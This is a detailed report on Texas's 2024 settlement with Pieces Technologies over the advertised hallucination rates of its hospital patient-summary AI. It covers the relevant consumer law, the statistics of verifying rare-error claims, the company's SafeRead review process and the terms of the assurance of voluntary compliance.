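# The 2024 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over the accuracy of its hospital AI

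## The company, the product and the Texas consumer law

On 18 September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company that sells AI software to hospitals. The software turns patients' records into short summaries for doctors and nurses. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, its own measure of serious errors in those summaries. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) alleged that this and similar figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It paid no penalty (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*), but agreed to disclose for five years how it calculates such figures and what risks its products carry.

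### Pieces and its hospital customers

Pieces began as research at Parkland Health and Hospital System, a safety-net hospital in Dallas that treats patients whether or not they can pay. Its founder, Ruben Amarasingham, practised hospital medicine for 13 years and was Parkland's associate chief of medicine, according to a biography from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He told MedCity News in *Founder of PCCI talks about path to Pieces Tech launch* (2016) that the researchers first studied whether software could predict clinical events at all, then whether it could do so in real time, and then how to fit the predictions into daily practice. In 2012 the project left the hospital and became a nonprofit, the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, which received $45 million in grants.

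Pieces Technologies announced its launch as a commercial company in March 2016, with $21.6 million from investors. Two investment firms led the round, joined by the Parkland nonprofit and two health systems, Children's Health of Dallas and OSF HealthCare of Peoria, Illinois. The early software used patient data to predict events that hospitals try to prevent, such as avoidable deaths and repeat admissions, but it did not write summaries. A companion product called Iris helped homeless shelters and food banks keep track of their clients. A later round, led by a fund of the American Hospital Association, raised $25.7 million, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *OSF HealthCare, Children's Health join $25M funding for social determinants software*.

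Generative AI came to dominate Pieces Technologies' business within about a year. The company announced its millionth hospital summary in August 2023. Later that year the company, by then in the Dallas suburb of Irving, put the count above 2 million, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*. On 10 September 2024 it reported a total of more than 5.4 million and announced $25 million in new financing, made up of new equity and earlier loans converted into shares (Pieces Technologies, 2024). Children's Health and OSF HealthCare invested again.

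The product's users included Houston Methodist and Children's Health. Children's Health also owned part of Pieces, so it was well placed to ask for evidence that an ordinary buyer would never see, but it also gained when the product sold. Neither fact establishes whether a hospital believed the advertised error rate, but these were large institutions with their own medical and technical staff, unlike the individual shoppers people usually associate with consumer law.

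### From the patient's record to the summary

A hospital patient's electronic record grows as doctors and nurses add notes, laboratories return results and bedside machines log vital signs. One patient's record can run up to 6,000 pages, according to D Magazine, a Dallas monthly. The Texas Attorney General said at least four major Texas hospitals sent patient data to Pieces in real time.

The software uses that data to draft what Pieces calls a "working summary", which describes the patient's course in the hospital in about 100 words, however long the stay or complex the case. D Magazine gave the length as 150 words and reported that the software updates the text every two minutes as new information arrives. Pieces checks for errors with a programme called SafeRead, which combines a second layer of AI with review by board-certified clinicians. Staff at Children's Health can see the finished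 text inside Epic, the hospital's record system, without opening another program.

Doctors, nurses and case managers (who coordinate a patient's care and discharge) then work from it. Pieces Technologies' *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations* lists handoffs first among the uses. In a handoff, one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to another, usually at a change of shift, and the incoming clinician has a few minutes to learn what matters. Houston Methodist has described using the software for handoffs between nurses, between physicians, and from the emergency department to the wards.

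The other main use is discharge planning. Case managers need to know what is keeping a patient in the hospital, such as a missing test or the lack of a place in a rehabilitation centre. Pieces sells predicted discharge dates alongside the summaries. In its case study *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform*, the company reported an "adjusted" success rate of 73.7% for predictions that a patient would leave that day or the next, against 20.5% for the hospital's manual process. Pieces did not name the hospital or explain the adjustment, so the comparison is hard to evaluate.

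Software that generates a summary writes new sentences instead of copying them from the record, so a sentence can be fluent and medically plausible without any basis in the record. This is usually called hallucination. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces used the term for incorrect or misleading outputs, which in a summary are usually statements the source record does not support.

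In an invented example, a patient's doctor stops a blood thinner on Tuesday because of internal bleeding and notes this in the record. That evening's summary lists the patient as "continuing" the drug. The doctor who takes over for the night has a dozen patients to learn about, trusts the summary and orders the next dose. The record was correct, but the summary saves time because readers do not go back to the record, so the people who rely on it most are the least likely to catch the mistake.

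Errors of this kind were common in general-purpose models at the time of the settlement. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* describes a test in which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a company that works on detecting hallucinations, had two models summarise 50 detailed medical notes. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 21 summaries with incorrect information, and Meta's Llama-3 made 19 such errors. The test did not include Pieces' product, which has additional checks, so it gives no estimate of Pieces' error rate. It shows how many errors those checks would have had to remove if the product's underlying model was of similar quality.

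A summary can also mislead by what it leaves out. Researchers at Stanford University (2026) asked physicians for feedback on omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations in 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries, and the physicians found some omissions. If the invented summary above had left out the bleeding, every sentence in it could have been true, but the night doctor would have been no better off.

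### What Texas law forbids

Texas acted under a general statute, the Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act of 1973, or DTPA. Section 17.46 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce and lists 34 examples. Two closely fit a dispute about accuracy. A seller may not represent that a service has characteristics, uses or benefits it lacks, or that it is of a particular standard or quality when it is of another. A third bars sellers from withholding known information to win a sale the buyer would otherwise have refused.

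The first two examples do not require that the seller knew the claim was false, so an honest miscalculation could break the law. The state can also act against deceptive practices that are not among the 34 examples. The legislature directed Texas courts to interpret "deceptive" by looking to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and to federal court decisions. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) points out that the commission's guidance on AI advertising includes a warning that claims without scientific support could be deceptive.

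Section 17.47 lets the attorney general's consumer protection division sue if it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, has broken it or is about to, and if it considers a suit to be in the public interest. The division can ask a court for an injunction, compensation for people who lost money, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The maximum penalty was $20,000 until 2019, when the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* halved it.

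The total penalty at $10,000 per violation depends on how violations are counted, and the statute does not define "violation". Fincher and Davis (2016), in *The Role of the Texas Attorney General in Consumer Protection*, argued that the state may treat each event or transaction as a separate violation. Davis was then a deputy attorney general, so this is close to the office's own position. If a court had counted one violation for each of the four hospitals, Pieces could have owed at most $40,000. Counting every sales presentation or every appearance of the advertisement could have produced a far higher total. The court would also have had to consider the seriousness of the conduct, the amount needed to deter a repeat, the economic effect on the company and whether the company knew it was breaking the law.

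The state has less to prove than a customer does. A customer who sues under section 17.50 over a false advertisement must show that they relied on it and that it caused them a loss. Fincher and Davis explain that the state has to show neither, because its purpose is to remove deceptive practices from the market, not to compensate one buyer. The law firm King & Spalding reads the statute the same way. Texas could therefore have sued Pieces even if no patient had been injured and no hospital regretted its purchase.

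### Does the law protect hospitals?

Pieces advertised to hospitals, and Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* singled this out as the notable feature of the case. In private suits, a defendant can often object successfully that a hospital is not a consumer. The Texas Legislature's definition of "consumer" includes businesses, but excludes any business that has assets of $25 million or more or is controlled by a company that size. A large private hospital system would almost certainly exceed that limit. The exclusion might not apply to a public hospital, since it does not cover the state or its subdivisions.

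The state's power to sue does not depend on that definition. The ban in section 17.46 covers any trade or commerce, which the legislature defined to include advertising and anything "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this state." Section 17.47 lets the state sue any person who breaks the ban and sets no condition on who the buyer is. Patients whose doctors rely on the summaries are among the people affected.

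Pieces could still have argued that the DTPA did not apply. The law's stated purpose is to protect consumers, and section 17.49 exempts claims from written contracts above $100,000 where the buyer had its own lawyer, as well as cases that arise from transactions above $500,000. Hospital software can easily cost that much. The state could have replied that its case arose from public advertising and not from any one contract. That seems the better reading of the text, but no judge had to decide the question because of the settlement.

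### What an assurance of voluntary compliance is

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the division may accept under section 17.58 instead of suing. It takes effect only after the parties file it in a district court, either where the company operates or in Travis County, the seat of state government, and the court approves it. The state may insist that the company return money it obtained unlawfully. Fincher and Davis add that an assurance can include civil penalties and legal fees, so the form of the settlement does not explain why Pieces paid nothing.

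By statute, an assurance is not an admission that the company broke the law, so nobody can cite it as proof that Pieces deceived its customers. The rest of the statutory section is slightly inconsistent with this, since it refers to acts that violate the DTPA and to "the person in violation", but the text is clear about the assurance's legal effect.

Failure to comply with the assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, so a court will presume one unless the company produces evidence to the contrary. If Pieces published a new accuracy figure without the explanation it promised, the state would not have to begin by proving that the figure misled anyone. It could prove that the explanation was missing, and Pieces would then have to rebut the presumption. The state keeps this advantage unless both sides agree to rescind the assurance or a court voids it for good cause. The state can also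 reopen the matter at any time, and customers keep whatever right to sue they already had.

An assurance makes less information public than a trial would, and the state may never have to disclose what it found. Before any suit, the division can demand a company's documents and question people under oath. Documents obtained by demand stay within the attorney general's office unless the company consents, a court orders their release or the state uses them in enforcement.

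### June to September 2024

On 4 June 2024 Paxton announced a new team to enforce the state's privacy laws and said its targets would include companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The team belongs to the consumer protection division, and Paxton's office expected it to become one of the largest of its kind in the country, according to The Katy News' *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*. It enforces the DTPA, among other laws. The HIPAA Journal describes the Pieces investigation as part of this initiative, and Law360 infers from the assurance that the team's leaders took an active part in it.

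Pieces signed the assurance on 5 August, nine weeks after the team's launch. That is a short time to open an investigation, gather documents and negotiate terms, so the work may well have started before the team existed. The assurance was filed in Dallas County on 21 August under the number DC-24-13476.

Pieces announced its $25 million financing on 10 September, almost three weeks after the filing, and did not mention the assurance in the press release. Investors may still have known of it. A representative told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been open with its stakeholders, including about the agreement. Paxton announced the settlement eight days after the financing news.

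## The advertised hallucination rate and what it would take to support it

The accuracy claim that Texas challenged became a hundred times stronger within a few months in 2023. On 9 August, when Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its millionth summary, the points under the headline gave a "very low hallucination rate of <.001", and the text below them gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. Both rates are less than 1 in 1,000, but the points left out the word "severe" and so seemed to cover every hallucination, however trivial.

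Pieces Technologies advertised a stronger figure 14 weeks later, on 14 November, in *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023). It claimed an "observed severe hallucination rate of less than 0.001%", which means fewer than 1 in 100,000. Dallas Innovates repeated the new figure. Pieces did not mention the August figure or explain the difference. The two claims could both be true, because a rate below 1 in 100,000 is also below 1 in 1,000. Ruben Amarasingham, the chief executive, had said in August that the error rate was "improving rapidly" and was on track to fall below 1 error in 1 million summaries.

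According to Fierce Healthcare, the assurance quotes claims of a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. The law firm Baker Donelson treats them as a single hallucination rate, while the trade publication Healthcare Dive lists them as separate measures. Neither explains whether "critical" and "severe" were different classes of error or two names for the same one.

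Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. If the rates count errors per summary, they allow the following totals:

| Where the figure appeared | Wording | As a fraction | Ceiling for 5.4 million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, under the headline | hallucination rate "<.001" | 1 in 1,000 | 5,400 |
| August 2023, text | severe rate below 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,400 |
| August 2023, stated goal | below 1 error in 1 million summaries | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 5 |
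| November 2023 | severe rate below 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |
| Court filing | critical rate below 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |
| Court filing | severe rate below 1 per 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 54 |

A hospital with 100,000 summaries a year would have to plan for up to 100 severe errors under the August figure, but no more than about one under the November figure.

### What the number leaves undefined

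The advertised rates do not name a unit. The table treats them as errors per summary, as Amarasingham's goal of 1 error in 1 million summaries suggests. But a 100-word summary might contain ten sentences and more than ten separate facts. If Pieces had counted sentences, 1 error per 100,000 sentences would mean an error in about 1 summary in 10,000, or 540 of the 5.4 million.

In August, Pieces compared its hallucination rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. The choice of unit affects this comparison too, because a full record is much longer than a summary and has more room for mistakes. A summary that repeats an error from the record is also wrong, but it contains no hallucination in the usual sense.

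Pieces called its November rate "observed", which doesn't specify how the rate was calculated. If a company produced 2 million summaries, reviewed 10,000 of them and found ten severe errors, it could divide the errors by the summaries it reviewed and get 1 in 1,000, or by all the summaries it produced and get 1 in 200,000. The second calculation includes 1,990,000 summaries that nobody checked, so only the first estimates how often the software makes severe errors. The November release does not give the number of summaries reviewed or errors found.

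The advertised rate covers only "severe" hallucinations. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of software that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient. A false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while a false statement that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Counting only severe errors is therefore reasonable, and arguably more useful to a hospital than counting every one, but the rate then depends mostly on which errors the company classes as severe.

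Other companies set different thresholds for a major error. Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes, classes an unsupported claim as "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would "most likely" harm care if left uncorrected. Researchers at another vendor, Tortus, count an error as major if it *could* change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Suppose a summary gives the wrong date for a normal scan. That could lead a doctor to skip a repeat scan, but it most likely would not, so the error might be major by Tortus' test and minor by Abridge's.

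Pieces said in a statement that appears in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) that it has its own classification, "based on severity", and that no industry-wide system existed. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the assurance's broad definition of hallucination as "incorrect or misleading" output. This definition covers even a true statement that misleads its reader, as Reiter thinks any definition should, but a hospital cannot tell from it which errors Pieces would call severe.

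A rate can also describe either the software's first draft or the corrected text. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* describes a system in which automated "verifiers" find unsupported passages, delete or edit them, and check the result again. The rate after correction matters more to a doctor, if the summary is corrected before the doctor reads it. But if the same verifiers both guide the corrections and measure the final rate, that rate can fall almost to zero while every error they cannot detect stays in the text.

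Human reviewers miss errors too. In the August release, Nicholas Desai, a Houston Methodist executive, cited the "low percentage of edits" that clinicians had made to the summaries as a sign of their quality. Few edits can mean that a summary has few errors, but they can also mean that it reads well enough for people to stop checking. In a study at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-drafted discharge summaries, yet senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

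### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose Pieces settled all these definitions, and physicians then compared a random sample of summaries with the patients' records and found no severe errors. This would not show that the rate was zero, because a small sample can miss a rare error by chance.

If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3. Finding no severe errors in *n* summaries therefore supports a rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the physicians would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000.

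The 95% confidence level is a scientific convention, and the DTPA sets no statistical threshold. A company might reasonably accept less certainty, but even at 80% confidence, the clean sample would still have to contain about 160,000 summaries.

At an optimistic five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take one physician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. In a test by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Mendel, a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, Clinical Trials Arena reported. At that speed, the job would take 460,000 hours. The summaries in that test were about 500 words long, roughly five times the length of Pieces' summaries, so 92 minutes may be too high. But each covered a single medical note, while a Pieces summary can draw on thousands of pages.

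The August claim of a rate below 1 in 1,000 would have been far easier to support. It would have required a sample of 3,000 summaries with no hallucinations, which would take 250 hours to review at five minutes each.

All these figures assume that the summaries are independent, but Pieces' summaries were not. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries per patient, and a mistake in one version can carry over into the next. A sample with many summaries of the same patients contains less information than the same number of independent summaries, so the required sample would probably be larger.

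### SafeRead

Pieces' checking programme, SafeRead, uses software to reduce this work. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that it picks summaries at random and passes them to a second, "adversarial" AI, which compares each summary with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the errors are severe, corrects them and comments on the changes. In September 2024 Pieces described the programme as "patent-pending".

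If the AI flagged 1% of a sample of 300,000 summaries, physicians would have 3,000 to read. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25,000 hours for the full sample.

But the physicians never see the summaries that the AI passes. If the AI catches a share *s* of all severe errors, and the physicians find none in the flagged summaries, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(*ns*) instead of 3/*n*. For a sample of 300,000, an AI that catches 90% of severe errors gives a limit of 1.1 per 100,000, which nearly supports the advertised figure. The limit rises to 2 per 100,000 if the AI catches half of them, and to 10 per 100,000, ten times what Pieces advertised, if it catches a tenth. Any errors that the physicians overlook in the flagged summaries weaken the result further.

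So the claim needs evidence about the AI's miss rate. A company can get this fairly cheaply by planting severe errors in otherwise correct summaries and counting how many the AI catches. If the AI catches all of 300 planted errors, the same 3/*n* rule puts its miss rate below 1%. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A language model's own mistakes tend to be plausible, and a second model with similar training may miss them.

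The Amherst test gives some support to SafeRead's general design. Mendel's detection software, Hypercube, reported too many hallucinations, but it also found some that human experts had missed. The researchers proposed using it before expert review, which is roughly how SafeRead works. However, Mendel was testing a product it sells, and the test does not show how well Pieces' AI performs.

SafeRead's sampling also limits how much its physicians can improve the summaries directly, because they can correct only the sampled summaries that the AI flagged. Errors in the rest remain unless Pieces' other automated checks remove them or the company uses the physicians' comments to improve the software.

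Pieces backed its claims with a contractual guarantee. In August it said it guaranteed its low hallucination rate through SafeRead. In November it promised "very low rates" of severe hallucinations, audited through the same programme, but did not attach the 0.001% figure to the guarantee. A company that expected frequent severe errors would probably hesitate to make such a promise, so the guarantee gives the claims some support. But if the guarantee relies on SafeRead's error count, an error that SafeRead misses may never count against it.

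The company's press releases and its spokesperson's account do not give SafeRead's sample size, the share of summaries it flags or its miss rate. Pieces has a paper on classifying, detecting and preventing hallucinatory errors that probably includes its severity classes and test results, but a copy could not be obtained.

### Error rates in other products

Researchers have found far higher hallucination rates in other medical summaries than the rate Pieces advertised. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check them. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained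 a hallucination. The reviewers judged 84 of those (44%) to be major.

If each sentence in a ten-sentence summary independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.9853¹⁰, or about 86%. About 14% of such summaries would therefore contain at least one hallucination. The same calculation for major hallucinations alone gives about 6%. In practice, errors may cluster in some summaries, which would lower the share of summaries affected.

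The average also combines versions of the system with very different error rates. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each. In one, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the notes contained 25 major hallucinations. An experiment with a simpler design had produced four, and a revised prompt reduced that to one. Instructions alone can evidently change the error rate many times over, which makes it more plausible that a company that has spent years on a single product could do much better than the average. But one major error in 25 notes is still 4%, and 25 notes are far too few to show a rate close to 1 in 100,000.

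The 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues lists its authors as employees of Tortus, which had an interest in showing that careful design reduces errors. But they published their definitions, sample size and the number of errors they found, so a reader can see what the 1.47% means.

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, studied a product in everyday use at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto. The two physical therapists compared 11 randomly chosen AI drafts with the patients' records and found at least one error in nine of them. They counted 19 hallucinations and judged ten of them major, using a version of Asgari and colleagues' test that they had adapted to rehabilitation. These were uncorrected drafts, and the hospital required a therapist to check each one before it became final. With only 11 drafts, the true share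 with errors could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

Therapists at the hospital took a median of ten minutes to check, correct and finish a summary. At that pace, reviewing 300,000 summaries would take 50,000 hours.

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) addressed severity by adapting an engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail and ranking them by risk. A panel of eight experts defined 14 types of failure in AI-written summaries, with five-point scales for how often each occurs, how severe it is and how easily a reader would detect it. Reviewers then applied the scheme to 36 discharge summaries of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Their agreement improved between the first and second rounds, and was good for severity. This suggests that clinicians can learn to apply a published severity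 scale consistently, even without an industry standard. But reviewers with good overall agreement can still disagree on some cases, and a few such cases could decide whether a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 is true.

The field has no common measure for comparing all these results. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found 21 relevant sources, only five of which tested hallucinations or the reliability of AI output directly. The review did not combine the numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

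For similar reasons, none of these studies refutes Pieces' claim. They tested other software on other tasks, mostly without the extra checks that Pieces describes, and many of the errors they counted as major may not be ones Pieces would call severe. But if 6% of Pieces' first drafts had major errors, as in the ten-sentence example, its checks would have had to remove all but about 1 in 6,000 of those errors to reach the advertised rate. A narrower definition of "severe" would make that rate easier to reach.

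Pieces' own review data could be used to test the claim directly. The company's spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that it gave the attorney general's office extensive documentation of its classification system, supporting evidence and calculations. Texas still alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate", but did not publish a rate of its own.

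## What the agreement requires, and why there was no penalty

The assurance controls how Pieces may advertise its accuracy figures and what the company must tell its customers. It did not determine Pieces' true error rate, and it does not require the company to meet a particular rate.

### Advertised figures

Whenever Pieces advertises a metric, benchmark or similar measurement of its AI's output, paragraph 17 requires the company to disclose "the meaning or definition" of the measure and the method it used to calculate it. Both disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous", which Jennifer Rangel, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, explains as readily noticeable and understandable to an ordinary person (Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). A definition that appeared only in a technical paper would probably fail that test.

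Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor to assess its products, and keep its advertising within the auditor's findings. The assurance makes this audit optional, as Kelley Drye recognised, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) presents it as compulsory. An audit would suit a company that wanted to keep the details of its error classification out of its advertisements. It would not make a figure of 1 in 100,000 any easier to prove, since the auditor would need as large a sample. But unlike someone reading an advertisement, an auditor could plant errors to test SafeRead's AI.

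This paragraph of the agreement requires nothing of a company that advertises no figures. Pieces could comply by no longer advertising a hallucination rate, and hospitals would then know less about how often the company believes its software fails.

### A version that would comply

An advertisement that states the original severe hallucination rate and meets paragraph 17 might read as follows. The definitions and all numbers except the headline rate are invented.

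> The severe hallucination rate is less than 1 per 100,000 summaries. A severe hallucination is a statement that the patient's record does not support and that would probably cause death or lasting injury if a clinician acted on it. Pieces took a random sample of 320,000 summaries from the 2.1 million its software wrote for nine hospitals between January and June. A second AI system compared each sampled summary with the patient's record and flagged 2,900. Physicians read the flagged summaries and found two severe hallucinations. Pieces calculated the rate by dividing two by 320,000.

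With this information, a hospital would know that the rate counts errors per summary, not per sentence. It could divide the two errors by the 320,000 summaries in the sample, which gives about 0.6 per 100,000. It could also calculate that the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 2 per 100,000, so the sample is compatible with a rate twice as high as the headline rate. A careful reader would also notice if Pieces had divided by all 2.1 million summaries instead of by the sample.

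The same advertisement could still mislead. The text does not give the share of severe errors that the AI catches. If it catches half, the sample probably contained about four severe errors, or 1.25 per 100,000, which is above the advertised limit. Texas could argue that the AI's miss rate is part of the "method", but the agreement does not clearly require Pieces to publish that rate.

The definition excludes errors that could delay a patient's treatment but would probably not cause lasting injury. If the physicians also found 640 such errors, or one in every 500 summaries, paragraph 17 would not require Pieces to mention them. The definition also does not cover omissions, so a summary that failed to mention a patient's internal bleeding would count as free of severe errors. Pieces could also choose the six months in which its software did best.

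A much shorter advertisement might also comply. It could define a severe hallucination in one sentence and say that Pieces calculates the rate from "AI and physician review of a random sample". According to Law360, Pieces must disclose the "method, procedure, or any other process" behind the figure, which does not obviously include the sample size or the number of errors. Without those details, a reader could check almost nothing. How much hospitals gain from paragraph 17 therefore depends on how much detail Pieces volunteers and how strictly the state interprets the word "method".

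### Claims that Pieces may not make

Paragraph 18 covers some of these gaps. It bans false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the products, including their accuracy, reliability and efficacy and how Pieces measures them. An advertisement that met every requirement of paragraph 17 could still breach the assurance if its overall effect was misleading. It might be misleading if a headline about severe errors obscured 640 lesser ones, particularly if the advertisement implied that the summaries had almost no errors of any kind.

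The word "unsubstantiated" makes the state's task easier. Texas would need a better estimate of its own to show that a rate of 1 in 100,000 is false, but it can show that the rate is unsubstantiated by showing only that Pieces lacks adequate evidence for it. The claim could therefore breach the assurance even if it later turned out to be true. The assurance does not define adequate evidence, so a court would have to decide if Pieces and the state disagreed over whether, for example, a sample of 50,000 summaries was enough.

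The paragraph also prohibits undisclosed paid endorsements, which matters because some customers in this market are also investors. If an executive of Children's Health praised the software in an advertisement, readers would want to know that the hospital system owns part of Pieces, and the company would be unwise to leave that out.

### What customers must receive

Paragraph 19 does not depend on advertising. Pieces owes every current and future customer documentation of any harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover. The documentation must cover at least:

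- the types of data and models used to train the products;
- their intended purpose and use;
- their limitations, including risks to patients and to healthcare providers;
- misuses that make inaccurate output or harm more likely;
- anything else that users reasonably need to understand the output, watch for patterns of error and avoid misuse.

This disclosure requirement may help a hospital more than the advertising rules do. If Pieces knew that its software tended to miss recent changes in medication, as in the invented case of the blood thinner, it would have to tell the hospital. The hospital could then instruct its staff to check drug lists against the record at every handoff. It would not know to do this from an overall error rate alone, even an accurate one.

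The duty covers limitations that are "reasonably knowable", so Pieces cannot avoid it by declining to investigate. Pieces would also find it harder to claim ignorance because the physicians in its own checking programme will notice which mistakes recur.

However, the documents go to customers, not the public, and a hospital's purchasing department may receive them without the night doctor ever seeing them. Paragraph 19 also does not require Pieces to give customers an error rate, so the company could describe every type of mistake its software makes without saying how often each one happens.

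### How Texas can enforce the terms

The state checks compliance by sending Pieces a written request, which the company must answer under oath within 30 business days, or about six weeks. Privacy World mistakenly gives the deadline as 30 days. Law360 describes the duty to demonstrate compliance as indefinite, but the assurance lasts five years.

Pieces told Legal Newsline that an expiry date is "not the norm" for such agreements. The state may also rescind the assurance early, at Pieces' request, one year after it takes effect. The decision is at the state's sole discretion, so even a perfect record would not entitle the company to release. Rescission would end the presumption that a breach of the assurance violates the DTPA, but the DTPA would still apply to Pieces as it does to any other seller.

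In return, Texas released its claims over the advertised figures. The DTPA lets the attorney general reopen a matter that an assurance has closed, which is hard to reconcile with a release. If Texas later sought a penalty for the 2023 advertisements, Pieces would presumably rely on the release as a defence, but the release would not cover a new advertisement that broke the terms.

The release binds only the state. Paragraph 24 preserves private claims, so a hospital that believes Pieces misled it can still sue. Most large private hospital systems are too big to count as consumers under the DTPA, but that limit does not apply to breach-of-contract claims. A customer whose contract contains the guarantee Pieces advertised in 2023 could try to enforce that guarantee, but would have to prove the breach with its own evidence.

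### Why Pieces paid nothing

The assurance contains no civil penalty and no restitution, and each side bears its own costs. Pieces still had to pay its lawyers, and to pay for preparing the documentation and answering the state's requests. Casady (2024), in *Litigation Roundup*, lists three of the company's lawyers, from two firms.

Neither side has published a reason why the settlement required no payment. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it signed "to demonstrate leadership, transparency, and collaboration", which explains why the company might accept duties but not why the state asked for no money. Privacy World and Law360 both remark on the missing penalty without explaining it. Rangel describes an exchange in which Pieces accepted the duties and the state gave up its claims. That describes the terms accurately, but Texas could have demanded a payment as well.

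One possible reason for the lack of a penalty is that Texas doubted it could prove its case. It published no error rate of its own, and a trial would have depended on thousands of clinical judgements about which errors were severe. But companies often pay to settle claims that the state has not proved, so weak evidence would better explain a small payment than no payment.

The lack of restitution is easier to understand, because Texas would have needed to work out what each hospital lost by believing the advertised rate, and it did not publicly identify any such loss. A hospital might have bought the software to save time and paid the same price if the advertised rate had been 1 in 1,000. Children's Health owned part of Pieces, so it would have borne part of the cost of any refund it received.

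Texas may also have wanted disclosure more than money. A short negotiation bound Pieces to five years of duties and gave the new privacy team an early result. Demanding a large penalty might have pushed Pieces into court, where a judge could have ruled that the DTPA did not cover sales to hospitals. This explanation fits the terms, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

The DTPA allowed a penalty. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Texas asked for the law's maximum of $10,000 per violation when it sued OpenAI in October 2026.

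### Court approval and the sale of Pieces

The five years begin when the court approves the assurance. On 20 September 2024 Rangel expected approval "in the coming weeks" and expected the duties to continue through 2029. Casady reported three days later that the case was before Judge Gena Slaughter of the Dallas County District Court. Coverage by law firms and the legal press does not confirm that Slaughter signed the order or give a date of approval. If she signed it that autumn, the duties will expire in autumn 2029, and Pieces could first have asked for rescission in autumn 2025. It is unclear whether the company did.

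On 30 September 2025 Smarter Technologies, a Dallas company that automates hospital billing and administration, announced that it had acquired Pieces. It did not disclose the price, according to LevinPro Healthcare M&A's *Smarter Technologies Buys Pieces Technologies and Launches SmarterNotes*. Smarter Technologies had been formed that May from three companies backed by New Mountain Capital, a New York investment firm, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

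Smarter Technologies did not mention the assurance in its announcement, or specify whether it had bought shares in Pieces or only the company's assets. If it bought the shares, Pieces is the same legal entity under a new owner and is still bound by the assurance. If it bought only the assets, it may not be bound, because in Texas the buyer of a company's assets does not generally take on the seller's obligations unless it agrees to. The assurance has clauses on successors and on changes in the company's structure, which give Texas a basis for arguing that the duties passed to the buyer with the product, but a buyer that never signed the assurance could dispute that.

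Dallas Innovates describes Pieces as now one of New Mountain's portfolio companies, along with the businesses that formed Smarter Technologies. This suggests that Pieces survived as a company, which would support the view that its duties survived too. But a news report's wording is weak evidence of a sale's legal form.

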